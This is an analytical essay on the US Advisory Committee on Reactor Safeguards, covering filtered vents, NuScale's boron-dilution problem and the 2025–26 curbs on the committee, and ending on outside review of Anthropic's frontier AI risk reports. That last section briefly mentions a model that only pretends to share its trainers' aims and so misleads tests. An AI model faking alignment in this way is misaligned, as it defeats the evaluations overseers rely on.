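The staff wanted Option 3, and the committee reviewed their draft at its meeting of 1–3 November 2012. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2012) records that speakers from Pilgrim Watch, Greenpeace and Beyond Nuclear asked for filters. Another member of the public, Bob Leyse, warned that vents would need to be much larger to handle a fast-moving accident.

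On 8 November the committee wrote to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, in favour of Option 4. It did not think the staff's estimates of risk, costs and benefits were enough by themselves to justify further measures, but it accepted that the estimates were uncertain and that small containments needed extra defence in depth. It considered the upgraded vents of Option 2 essential to any venting strategy, and said Option 4 might itself lead to filters. Two members added comments on MELCOR and MACCS, the computer codes the staff had used to model the accident and its consequences. The staff's write-ups of the MELCOR and MACCS analyses came to more than 100 pages.

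The case for Option 4 is that plants differ, and an owner might reduce releases more by adding water, cooling the molten core or changing how it vents than by buying a particular filter. The drawback is that the NRC would have to write the performance goals before owners had to meet them, whereas filters were available immediately and already used in other countries. PW, presumably Pilgrim Watch, called the committee's choice a "do nothing now" approach. It pointed out that NRC staff had seen filtered vents in Sweden and Switzerland that April.

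The committee's letter made the disagreement public before the NRC had released the staff's paper. An industry article reposted by Kearney (2012) reported that the staff preferred filters and the committee did not. Utilities and campaigners could therefore argue over the staff's recommendation before the commissioners formally received it on 26 November.

The staff answered each of the committee's four recommendations in NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2012), dated 11 December. They agreed with the committee on upgraded vents and defence in depth, and agreed that Option 4 could lead to filters, but they still thought that requiring filters was the best course. They explained that they had renamed Option 4 since the committee's review but left the proposal largely unchanged. This time the reply came about three months before the decision.

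The letters show that the disagreement was narrow. Both sides wanted the NRC to go further than its March 2012 order, with vents that would work in a severe accident. They disagreed about whether to specify a filter at once. A reader who knew only that the committee had "opposed filters" would not have known how much the two sides agreed on.

In January 2013 an industry representative told the commissioners that the industry, like the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, favoured Option 4, the performance-based approach. The commissioners asked the staff to explain how Option 4 would deal with fewer accident scenarios than Option 3. Their question was a fair test of the committee's advice, since flexibility is less attractive if it leaves some accidents uncovered.

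### The 2013 decision and the filtering rule

In March 2013 the Commission told its staff to strengthen the vent order and begin a rulemaking on cooling core debris and retaining radioactive material, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013). Beyond Nuclear (2014), which campaigned for filters, said a majority of commissioners had rejected the staff's recommendation.

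On 6 June the NRC replaced the 2012 order with one requiring vents that could operate in a severe accident, as both the committee and the staff had asked. The Commission's decision on filters was much closer to the committee's advice than to the staff's. Industry had argued for the same approach, however, so the decision does not prove that the committee persuaded the commissioners.

The Commission sided against the committee in 2011, when the committee wanted stricter conditions than the staff did, and largely sided with it in 2012, when it wanted a less prescriptive course. In both cases the Commission chose the option that required less of plant owners at the time. Two decisions by a changing group of commissioners cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to measure the committee's influence by how often the Commission agrees with it. They also show that independent safety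 advisers do not always push for the strictest rule.

The staff's reasoning had changed too. They had relied on a low estimate of risk and the absence of a rule requiring independence when considering pressure credit, but they treated defence in depth as the main reason to act on vents. The difference may be justified because small containments were more likely to fail in a severe accident, but a reader would need both sets of papers to ask the staff to explain it.

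By most accounts, the Commission abandoned the filtering rule in 2015 without requiring external filters. The committee had supported Option 4 partly because it could still lead to filters, while PW had warned that the option would only cause delay. PW's prediction proved more accurate. Owners had to install vents that would work in a severe accident, but the NRC did not require them to filter the gas released.

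## The NuScale reactor and a gap found late in the review

The disputes over pumps and vents concerned hazards that both the committee and the staff already knew about. The NuScale review was different. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, applied to the NRC in December 2016 to certify a small reactor. In February 2020, when the staff had just written a safety evaluation with no open items, the committee questioned something the staff had treated as settled. By June the company had changed the design.

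### Cooling without pumps

A NuScale plant would hold up to twelve reactor modules in one pool of water. According to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), each module would produce about 50 megawatts of electricity, somewhat less than Fermi. A steel containment vessel fits closely around each reactor vessel.

The cooling water circulates without a pump. The core heats the water, which rises through a central chimney called the riser. It cools as it passes over coiled steam-generator tubes, then sinks through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around the riser, back to the bottom of the core.

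In an accident, five emergency valves open. Three vent valves let steam into the containment, where it condenses on the cold wall. Two recirculation valves let the water back into the downcomer. One valve of each kind is enough, and all five open if the power fails, so the plant would be the first the NRC licensed without a safety-grade electricity supply.

The water contains dissolved boron, which helps the control rods restrain the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Operators need the most boron early in a fuel cycle, when the fuel is fresh.

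### How the boron moves

When this water boils, nearly all the boron stays in the liquid, and the steam condenses as almost pure water. If a module cools itself this way for hours, boron builds up in the core and riser, while water with little boron collects in the downcomer.

As long as the two bodies of water stay apart, the extra boron makes the core harder to restart. The danger comes if something pushes downcomer water into the core faster than it can mix. Suppose all the water starts at 1,200 parts per million of boron, and half of it is in the core and riser. If all the boron moves there, the concentration is 2,400 in that half and zero in the downcomer. Thorough mixing would bring everything back to 1,200. But if downcomer water filled the core without mixing, the core would have no boron at all, and the chain reaction might restart violently enough to damage the fuel. (The even split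 is invented, but 1,200 is a realistic figure for the start of a fuel cycle.)

NuScale had already acknowledged a milder kind of restart that did not depend on boron moving. Late in a fuel cycle, if the most effective control rod stuck outside a cold core, the chain reaction could resume after a day or two. Power would reach at most 2% of normal, and most committee members accepted an exemption for this kind of restart. Some thought NuScale should have strengthened the design instead.

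### Who noticed the problem

The staff were the first to ask about boron. On 29 May 2018 they asked NuScale to show how boron would move after the emergency valves opened, and whether diluted water from the containment could restart the core. They requested the boron concentration throughout the reactor and containment over time.

NuScale (2019) sent the third version of its answer that November. The company calculated that boron would accumulate in the core region over the first three days, so the core as a whole would not gradually become diluted. It said it had found no credible way for a large slug of unmixed, boron-free water to enter the core, because water would return from the containment too slowly. But as boron accumulates in the core, water elsewhere loses it, and NuScale gave much less attention to what that depleted water might do if something disturbed it.

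In slides for an ACRS subcommittee meeting in early March 2020, NuScale even cited "natural Boron redistribution" as one reason the reactor did not need a second system to keep it shut down.

In September 2019 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards decided to finish its NuScale review by concentrating on five subjects that cut across the chapters of the application, including boron dilution. On 19 and 20 February 2020 a subcommittee examined NuScale's methods for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents. The committee package of 21 February still listed the accident chapter among those on which the staff had no open items.

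On 27 February NuScale wrote a condition report, an internal record of an error. An NRC supervisor who later reviewed the history wrote that the report followed committee meetings "noting the downcomer dilution phenomena". The supervisor agreed that NuScale had identified, late in the process, some of the ways boron could become diluted, and that its original risk assessment had left out boron dilution.

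### What NuScale changed

At the committee's April meeting, NuScale said that a small leak was probably the worst case and that the company would change the signals that open the emergency valves. It sent the NRC the main amendments on 20 May and a further revision on 19 June.

The company added holes in the riser so that borated water could keep flowing into the downcomer when the water level fell below the riser's top. It also changed the emergency valve signals so that the valves would open before much diluted water had collected. Both changes dealt with the period before the valves open. Once the valves open, the water level drops below the new holes, and the downcomer can lose its boron within a few hours.

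| Stage of the accident | NuScale's response in 2020 | Position in July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Long passive cooling, emergency valves closed | Holes in the riser | Committee and staff satisfied |
| Small leak, emergency valves open late | New signals to open them sooner | Committee and staff satisfied |
| Recovery after the valves have opened | A statement that recovery must allow for dilution | Committee wanted more analysis; staff approved |

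ACRS wrote in *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), a letter of 1 June to the EDO, that it "cannot reach a final conclusion on the safety" of the design until NuScale had resolved the boron problem to the committee's satisfaction. It also doubted the company's risk figures. NuScale estimated that a module would suffer core damage about three times in ten billion years of operation, against an NRC benchmark of once in 10,000 years. The committee thought nobody could substantiate so large a margin while the analysis left out boron dilution.

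The NRC office reviewing the design replied 30 days later in *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020). Its staff promised to make sure the risk assessment reflected NuScale's solution. The committee had said that it could not yet reach a conclusion, and the staff answered only that they acknowledged its viewpoint.

### The argument about recovery

After an accident, operators would eventually want to refill the reactor and return it to normal. Three NuScale systems could add water, and in June the committee asked how each would affect the diluted water in the downcomer. Shanlai Lu, an NRC staff engineer, began to work out an answer and became alarmed.

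Preliminary calculations in Lu (2020), *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, indicated that cold water sprayed into the top of the vessel would condense the steam there. The drop in pressure could then draw up enough diluted water to replace all the water in the core within a minute. Flooding the containment could do the same in about 15 minutes. Lu refused to endorse the relevant parts of the staff's evaluation and suggested that NuScale add a passive device to supply boron.

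He also estimated the risk. He assumed that the emergency valves would open at least once in 1,000 years of operation, that there would be enough boron for the problem to arise during a third of the fuel cycle, and that operators would add water wrongly between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times. Multiplying these figures gives 0.33 to 3.3 core-damage accidents per million years. Lu's range went up to 33, which would require the valves to open ten times as often. Even 33 is below the NRC's benchmark of 100 per million years, but it is about 100,000 times NuScale's estimate. Lu also assumed that every such mistake by operators would destroy the core.

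The supervisor rejected Lu's conclusion. The NRC's research office had found that one of the three systems could cause a severe power surge, but only if there was a leak, the control rods failed to insert, the emergency valves failed, and the operators then injected water much faster than normal. Even partial insertion of the rods would probably prevent the surge. Lu thought the reactor could restart even with every rod inserted, so the two analyses disagreed about the physics as well as the probability. The supervisor also held that operators' mistakes belonged in the risk assessment rather than the standard accident analysis, that later applicants should address recovery instructions, and that the NRC should not prescribe a particular design change.

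The committee debated its letter in public on 10 July, before anyone had drafted it. In the transcript, ACRS's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session* (2020), Jose March-Leuba, the member who led on boron, explained how much reactivity the boron was holding back. Reactivity measures how far a core is from a steady chain reaction, and engineers count it in "dollars". Above one dollar, power can rise extremely fast because the reaction no longer depends on the small share of neutrons that fuel releases after a delay. Each part per million of boron is worth about 0.01% in reactivity, so 1,200 parts per million are worth about 12%, or 20 dollars at about 0.6% to the dollar.

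March-Leuba called the possible consequences "terrifying". Walter Kirchner, who led the NuScale review, replied that they were "unanalyzed", and Peter Riccardella objected that "terrifying" was not a fact. When March-Leuba said the diluted downcomer held 14 times as much water as the core, a staff member pointed out that this figure included water in the containment. Dennis Bley observed that the missing boron was still in the core and riser, so complete mixing would leave the core no worse off than before. By the end, the disagreement was about how fast the water would enter and how well it would mix, and March-Leuba said he had seen no calculation of either.

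Outsiders could follow most of this. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* quoted the June letter and March-Leuba's April remark that the modified design had "10 single failure points". But March-Leuba could not state some key numbers in open session because they were NuScale's commercial secrets, and the public version of Lu's evaluation has gaps for the same reason.

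### What the committee left for later

On 29 July the committee reported that the reactor could operate without undue risk to the public and that the NRC should certify it. It asked to review three unfinished matters later: tests of the emergency valves, a recovery strategy that would prevent a restart, and an updated risk assessment. A future applicant for a combined licence would have to supply the strategy and the assessment.

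Eight weeks earlier, the committee had said it could not reach a conclusion until NuScale had resolved the boron problem, but it now reached one with part of the problem unresolved. There was a case for leaving that part until later, since nobody had yet written the operating procedures or designed the rest of the plant, but changes are usually cheaper before a design is final. The unions had made a similar objection at Fermi, where the AEC also put off a safety question until a later licence.

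Work on the steam generators was also unfinished. Flow in their coiled tubes can surge back and forth, which might wear the tubes out, and NuScale had not shown that it understood this well enough. The staff proposed excluding the tubes' integrity from the certification, so a later applicant would have to prove it. The committee agreed, though some members thought NuScale should have finished the work first. The staff proposed similar exclusions for a shield wall and for leakage from a system that monitors gas after an accident.

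The EDO answered both of the committee's 29 July letters on 25 August, according to NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports*. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reported that the staff agreed the NRC should certify the design and that they acknowledged the committee's request to see the unfinished work. The staff approved the design the same month.

The committee did not discuss the replies until October. In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) complained that the staff had based their answer on two research papers but had not covered them in detail in their evaluation or presentations. He described three ways refilling the reactor could restore natural circulation and sweep diluted water into the core. He accepted that the analysis could wait until NuScale had designed the rest of the plant, but thought the NRC should not issue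 a combined licence without it.

In a letter of 4 November, ACRS (2020) told the EDO that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of its recommendations on boron. It did not request a response and planned to return to the subject when somebody applied to build a plant. The committee also reported the disagreement to the NRC's Chairman. The letter came too late to affect the staff's approval, but the Commission did not certify the design until 2023. The certification rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers the July 2020 revision of the application, so it includes the changes NuScale made that spring.

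NuScale then sought approval for a larger version, with 77 megawatts per module instead of 50. In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards started from its July 2020 report and concentrated on the differences between the designs. It again reviewed the chapters on accidents, emergency cooling and risk, where the boron questions had arisen. The NRC approved the larger version that year. The approval followed a new review of a changed design, so it does not show that the 2020 analysis was complete.

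### Had the staff missed it?

The case against giving the committee much credit is that it came late to a subject the staff and NuScale were already working on. The staff had identified boron dilution as a hazard in a question of May 2018, almost two years before the committee's February meeting. They had obtained three answers from NuScale and visited the company in October 2019 to review the evidence. Lu had already challenged the company's assumptions about mixing.

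But the staff had come to consider the issue settled. Their 2018 question concerned what happened after the emergency valves opened, and they had accepted NuScale's answer. The two design changes dealt with dilution before the valves opened. NuScale recorded its error a week after the February meeting, and both Lu and the supervisor, who disagreed about nearly everything else, linked the company's later work to the committee's comments. The documents therefore suggest that the committee found a gap the main review had missed. The staff deserve credit for raising the general hazard first and for the calculations that confirmed the changes worked.

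The committee found the problem late partly because of the order in which it worked. Its chronology lists 40 meetings on NuScale from March 2016 to July 2020, but the committee did not take up the company's methods for analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents until February 2020, and it then noticed the problem almost at once.

The boron issue probably added no more than about two months to a review that had already taken more than three years. About five months passed between the February meeting and the final report, but the committee also spent much of the spring on other parts of the design. Boron was the only technical subject on its NuScale agenda in June and July.

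The committee's approach also helps explain why it saw what the staff had missed. The application ran to 12,000 pages, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, and the staff evaluated it chapter by chapter. Emergency cooling, accident analysis and risk were in separate chapters, and the boron problem involved all three. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) later urged the committee to refocus the scope and depth of its reviews, as it had already done here. The committee had chosen a few subjects that crossed chapters, which probably worked better than rereading every chapter would have.

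One success cannot show how often a second review finds something important. The staff might also have caught the error later, when an applicant wrote operating procedures, but by then NuScale would have had to reopen a certified design to add the holes. The committee's questions also gave Lu a reason to examine recovery after an accident. The members had raised their concern without calculations, and his dissent supplied them.

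## The narrowing of the committee's role in 2025 and 2026

After NuScale, other companies were preparing applications for new designs, and in 2023 critics asked Congress to stop requiring the committee to review every application. In the debate that followed, most people agreed that the committee should skip some routine reviews but disagreed about whether the committee or the Commission should choose which ones.

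### The 2023 critique

Emche, Greenwald and colleagues wrote *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023) for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants new reactors built quickly to fight climate change. Three of the five authors worked for the Alliance and two for the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, including Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner. They spent more than 100 hours interviewing over 35 people, including current and former committee members, former commissioners and former NRC staff. They did not name the source of each complaint, so a reader cannot tell which came from people whose work the committee had criticised.

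They mainly argued that the law had not kept up with the industry. In 1957 almost everything about a power reactor was new, and the AEC's staff had little experience. By 2023 the United States had licensed more than 100 water-cooled reactors, and some NRC staff knew them at least as well as some committee members did. Section 182b still required a review of every application, even for a copy of a reactor the committee had already examined. Some interviewees feared that these reviews would fill the committee's calendar and delay newer designs.

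The paper also found that the staff and applicants were presenting the same material twice to nearly the same people. A subcommittee is supposed to have three to six members with relevant expertise, but seven to nine attended each of seven subcommittee meetings in late 2022, and eight attended the full committee's meeting that October.

Interviewees blamed both the staff and the committee for delays. The staff had agreed to send documents four weeks before a meeting but often sent them late, and missing a slot could cause a delay of several months. Committee members sometimes reopened questions that the staff had settled months earlier. This can waste time, but it is how the committee found the NuScale boron problem.

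Some of the complaints were about members' manners. Members had read newspapers during meetings, and some had treated presenters like doctoral students defending a dissertation. The staff rehearsed heavily in response, and the NRC billed applicants for the staff's time. The annual fees that all licence holders pay covered the committee's own costs, about $5 million to $5.5 million a year. The paper acknowledged that behaviour had improved a good deal since the late 1990s.

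Emche and colleagues wanted Congress to end mandatory review and confine the committee to new and safety-significant issues "at the direction of the Commission". They also wanted to end the fees companies pay for the reviews. They asked the Commission to set timetables, have a lawyer sit with the committee and take a larger part in choosing its members and chairman. They proposed a committee of about ten members, who would normally serve no more than two terms.

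Much of this, such as merging duplicate meetings and enforcing deadlines, would not affect the committee's independence. Letting the Commission choose the committee's subjects and chairman would affect it, because the Commission heads the agency whose work the committee checks.

The committee had already offered to narrow its own work. In October 2019 its chairman, Peter Riccardella, sent the NRC's chairman a set of criteria for choosing which subjects to review in depth. The criteria included whether an issue affected public safety, whether it involved new methods or technology, and whether the Commission had asked for the review. By then the committee was skipping some licence renewals and requests to raise a reactor's power by less than 7%. Under this scheme the Commission could add a subject, but the committee decided how to spend the rest of its time.

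### The case for letting the committee choose

Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) defended broad review in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. They were not opponents of new reactors. Richard Meserve had chaired the NRC, Matt Bowen had been a fellow at the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, and Rama Ponangi was still one.

They calculated that the committee's reviews had taken up about 3% to 11% of the time it took to license new reactors, or between one and four months of a three-year review. They could not estimate the full cost from public data, so they asked the NRC to disclose how much staff time the reviews took. The calendar estimate weakens the claim that the committee was a major cause of delay, though it leaves out the hours the staff spent rehearsing.

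Their examples of the committee's value came mostly from unfamiliar hazards. In 1959 the committee refused to accept a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, cooled by an organic liquid, without more substantial containment, and the applicant agreed to add it. In 1964 its concerns about control rods shooting out of the core at Connecticut Yankee led to changes in the design of large water-cooled reactors. These cases are good evidence for reviewing new designs, but little evidence for reviewing further copies of an old one.

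Bowen and colleagues accepted that point and proposed that Congress let the committee decline reviews it considered unnecessary, while leaving it the authority to decide which matters needed one. The Kemeny panel had suggested much the same after Three Mile Island, and the committee had agreed in 1980. Bowen and colleagues thought the committee's independence had become more important since then, because the Trump administration had challenged the NRC's own independence.

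### Section 4(b) and the Kemmerer review

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", on 23 May 2025. Section 4(b) required the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations. An executive order cannot repeal an Act of Congress, so the committee still had to report on every application for a construction permit or operating licence.

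The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drew up a flowchart to apply the order. The committee treated reviews of new reactors and of proposed safety standards as its minimum duties under the Act, and other work as something the Commission could refer to it. In those reviews, it would concentrate on issues that were "unique, novel and noteworthy", whereas the NRC later wrote "truly novel or noteworthy". Read literally, the committee's test was stricter, because an issue had to be all three.

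One of the first large reviews under the new approach covered TerraPower's application to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The committee scheduled a closed meeting with the staff for 11 September 2025 and five days of subcommittee meetings in October. According to PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* (2025), the full committee was to take up the permit at its meeting of 5–7 November and consider only issues that were truly new and important.

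These meetings spanned eight weeks, compared with more than four years for NuScale. The two reviews are not directly comparable, because current law requires the committee to review the Kemmerer reactor again before it operates. Members may also have seen parts of the design earlier, in topical reports. Even so, the schedule shows how quickly the committee could work once it limited its subjects.

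The same planning record shows how the committee set priorities. It put off a meeting on a Westinghouse method for analysing loss-of-coolant accidents "because it was not high priority". For another proposed plant, Long Mott, it made a preliminary assessment of which features were unique, novel and noteworthy before going further.

Concentrating on a few subjects had worked in the NuScale review, but the committee chose those subjects after more than three years of meetings about the design. A list drawn up at the start can cover only the new features that members have already recognised.

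The closed meetings also make the reviews harder to follow. Besides Kemmerer, the committee planned to discuss two new sets of licensing rules privately with the staff, one for very small reactors. Members can ask basic questions more efficiently this way, and they still have to put their formal advice in a public letter. But outsiders cannot see which concerns members raised in private and then dropped.

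Meanwhile, the order added to the committee's work under the Act. It required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and section 29 requires the committee to advise on proposed safety standards. In July 2026 the committee wrote about one package of changes, covering reactor licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites. It reviewed the unique, novel and noteworthy aspects of five topics in the package.

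### The November 2026 rule

The NRC moved to write section 4(b) into its regulations on 17 November 2026, when it published a direct final rule on the committee. Agencies use this procedure for changes they expect nobody to oppose. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The NRC published a matching proposed rule alongside it, and comments will count towards both.

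Objections can make a difference under this procedure, though perhaps only for a while. The NRC withdrew one amendment from an earlier direct final rule and let the rest take effect on 8 January 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the NRC withdrew a provision about protecting reactors against aircraft impacts after significant public comment, then reissued it as an ordinary final rule.

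The Act caps the committee at fifteen members but sets no minimum, and the rule adds a minimum of seven. The committee had worked with nine over the previous year, so the NRC expected no measurable saving. The minimum gives the committee some protection, because the Commission could otherwise shrink it by leaving seats empty. But seven members is few for a body that has to cover fuel, metals, electronics, accident analysis and plant operation, and four of them would make a quorum. The NRC was still recruiting a year after the executive order, with applications due by 30 July 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

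**Licence renewals.** The Commission would no longer have to send the committee applications to extend an operating licence. This is probably the easiest change to defend. Bowen and colleagues had themselves suggested that the NRC reconsider this requirement now that it had more experience. But some renewals raise new questions. Emche and colleagues gave the example of Seabrook in New Hampshire, where a chemical reaction was damaging the concrete. The Commission could still ask for the committee's advice on a case like that.

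The rule deletes language that allowed the Commission to refer changes to existing permits and licences to the committee. This should have little legal effect, because section 182b gives the Commission the same power.

The committee would no longer review the NRC's reactor safety research every three years. The committee reported in its 2019 letter that several commissioners considered these reviews an important part of its work. Without them, the NRC would lose a regular outside opinion on whether it is studying the right hazards, unless the Commission asked for one.

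Under the rule, the committee's reviews do not cover matters the NRC considers unrelated or tangential to a facility's safety. These include threat assessment, physical security, mock attacks on plants, and emergency preparedness beyond the site boundary. Leaving out security makes sense for a committee of reactor experts. Leaving out emergency planning is harder to justify, because both the committee's defenders and its critics had valued its work on the subject. Bowen and colleagues credited a 1966 report from the committee with eventually leading to minimum requirements for emergency plans. The interviewees in the 2023 critique praised its advice on smaller emergency zones for advanced reactors.

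The rule would end the committee's authority under section 2.809 to recommend that the Commission start a rulemaking, and its right to a reply within 90 days. No other provision requires the Commission to reply to the committee. The committee could probably still point out a weak regulation while reporting on a reactor, since section 29 requires it to advise on hazards, but the Commission would no longer have to answer, explain a refusal or publish the exchange.

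Daily practice might not change much, because the NRC already answers many of the committee's letters without a legal duty to do so and could continue. Losing the legal duty would matter when the Commission did not want to explain itself. The NRC's description of the rule as non-controversial is hard to accept for this provision, because the Kemeny panel had wanted a broader duty and the commissioners had divided even over this narrower one.

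The expected savings are modest. The NRC put the total at $16.1 million before discounting, or about $390,000 a year at a 7% discount rate. The annual figure is roughly 7% or 8% of the committee's yearly cost as given in the 2023 critique. The NRC's stronger argument is about attention, since a part-time committee that spends a day on a routine renewal has one less day for a new reactor.

The chairmen of the NRC and the committee both supported the rule. In an NRC statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the reform would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Committee chairman Greg Halnon called the rule "reflective of our mission". Halnon's comment carries some weight, but it is not formal advice from the committee.

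### The bill to make reviews depend on a request

Neither the executive order nor the November rule changed section 182b. On 9 July 2026, Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced H.R. 9613 to rewrite it, with Craig Goldman of Texas as a cosponsor. By November the House had passed the bill and it was waiting for the Senate, according to The Vanguard USA, which cited the American Nuclear Society.

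House members had proposed changes to the committee's work before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ACRS Reform Act* (2023) called on the NRC to work more actively with the committee's chairman. The House's *US HB9199* (2024) would have limited the types of application the committee reviewed and kept the cost out of companies' fees. Both ideas had appeared in the Alliance's critique.

Harshbarger's bill went further. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would have the committee review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests". The committee would also need a request before advising on reactor hazards or the adequacy of proposed safety standards. It could propose a subject but would need the Commission's agreement to take it up. Under this rule, the committee could not have sent its 1965 letter on pressure vessels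 unless the AEC had asked for it.

The Commission would also choose the committee's chair, whom members now elect. New members could serve only two terms unless the Commission found a compelling need for a third. As far as practicable, the committee would concentrate on new issues that were significant for safety, related directly to reactor design and had not been the subject of earlier committee action. That wording fits the boron problem well but Three Mile Island less well, since operators' instructions are not part of a reactor's design.

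The bill would go further than the executive order, although the American Nuclear Society described it as codifying the order. The order told the NRC to keep whatever the statute required, while the bill would remove the statutory requirement that the committee review each application.

Supporters make an argument close to the Alliance's. In *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (Office of Rep. Harshbarger), the bill's sponsor said the committee was essential when nuclear power was largely untested and the regulator had little expertise of its own. She argued that the NRC now has that expertise and that Congress did not design the old law for a wave of advanced reactors. Her press release, *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (Office of Rep. Harshbarger, 2026), said the bill would direct reviews to applications with real safety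 significance.

The main objection to the bill is that the Commission would choose what the committee reviews. Three months before Harshbarger introduced it, Bowen and colleagues published a proposal to let the committee itself decline routine reviews, such as one for the tenth copy of an approved reactor. If the committee must instead wait for a request, the Commission can also keep it away from an application on which its advice might be unwelcome. Supporters could reply that commissioners facing an unfamiliar reactor would want the committee's backing, if only to reassure the public. That is plausible for a famous new design, but less so for a problem that the staff believe they have already solved, because nobody would think to ask for the committee's advice.

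The bill keeps the duty to publish in almost the same words, but would apply it only to reports on reviews the Commission had requested. A Commission that expected doubts like those about Fermi could avoid them by not requesting a review.

### What the NRC could remove by itself

The changes of 2025 and 2026 tested each of the committee's powers against its legal basis:

| Duty or power | Legal basis | Who can remove it | Position in November 2026 |
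|---|---|---|---|
| Review each application for a construction permit or operating licence | Section 182b | Congress | In force; H.R. 9613 would require a request |
| Publish the report on an application | Section 182b | Congress | In force; H.R. 9613 would keep it for requested reviews |
| Advise on hazards and proposed safety standards | Section 29 | Congress | In force; H.R. 9613 would require a request |
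| Review licence renewals | NRC regulation | The NRC | Due to end on 1 February 2027 |
| Recommend new rules and receive a reply within 90 days | NRC regulation | The NRC | Due to end on 1 February 2027 |

The duty to publish has lasted since 1957, through the break-up of the AEC and an executive order hostile to much of the committee's work. The duty to reply has lasted since 1981, but the NRC could end it with one notice and a 30-day comment period. Only Congress could repeal the duty to publish, which would take votes in both houses and normally the president's signature. That gives opponents more chances to stop a repeal, although the House passed H.R. 9613 within about five months.

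The NRC can also narrow the committee's work through its charter. Emche and colleagues had suggested that the Commission use the charter to direct the committee towards new and important issues. The charter needs periodic renewal, which the NRC announces in the Federal Register, as in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Charter Renewal* (2020). The 2024 charter was due to expire on 2 December 2026, during the comment period on the new rule.

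Section 182b does not set the number of meetings, the subjects or the size of the committee, so the NRC and the committee could cut all three without breaking the law. The applicant, the staff and the public can still count on a published report for each new reactor, but the Act does not guarantee how much the committee will have examined before writing it.

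## Outside review of frontier AI risk reports

In the United States, outside experts review a frontier AI developer's own risk report, mostly on terms set by the developer's policy and its agreements with them. They have no licence application to report on, because a developer can release a model without a licence. A utility, by contrast, needs a licence before it can run a reactor, and the committee's report must be in the record of the application.

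Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed terms of this kind. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Readers can use METR's published reviews to compare the terms with what happened.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

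Under this version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company describes the threats it considered, the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Each report covers the models available to the public on a date up to 30 days before publication, along with some that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, which does not need an outside review. External reviewers therefore mostly examine models that people are already using, whereas the committee reviews a reactor before anyone builds it.

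Anthropic's general aim is to "work toward a practice" of comprehensive public review. Its firm commitment is narrower and applies only when a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means that Anthropic has concluded that the model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D).
- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that its readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions.

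Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. For the second, the decision belongs to its chief executive, its board, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors. It is reasonable not to require formal review of an unredacted report, since any expert could examine it. But review isn't required for a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold either.

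A model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could be capable of replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress could undergo "dramatic acceleration", which the company defines as twice the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally makes ninefold progress by tripling both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms. At twice the rate, it would make 81-fold progress over the same period, because it would complete two ninefold steps.

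These judgments are hard to make. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier R&D threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outside opinion is most needed when the evidence is this uncertain, but under the policy the company must make the judgment itself before a review becomes compulsory.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic has committed to carrying out any review the Trust requests. The Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary by thezvi.

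### Who reviews, and what they can read

Anthropic chooses its reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also excludes reviewers with close personal relationships at the company and advises against teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

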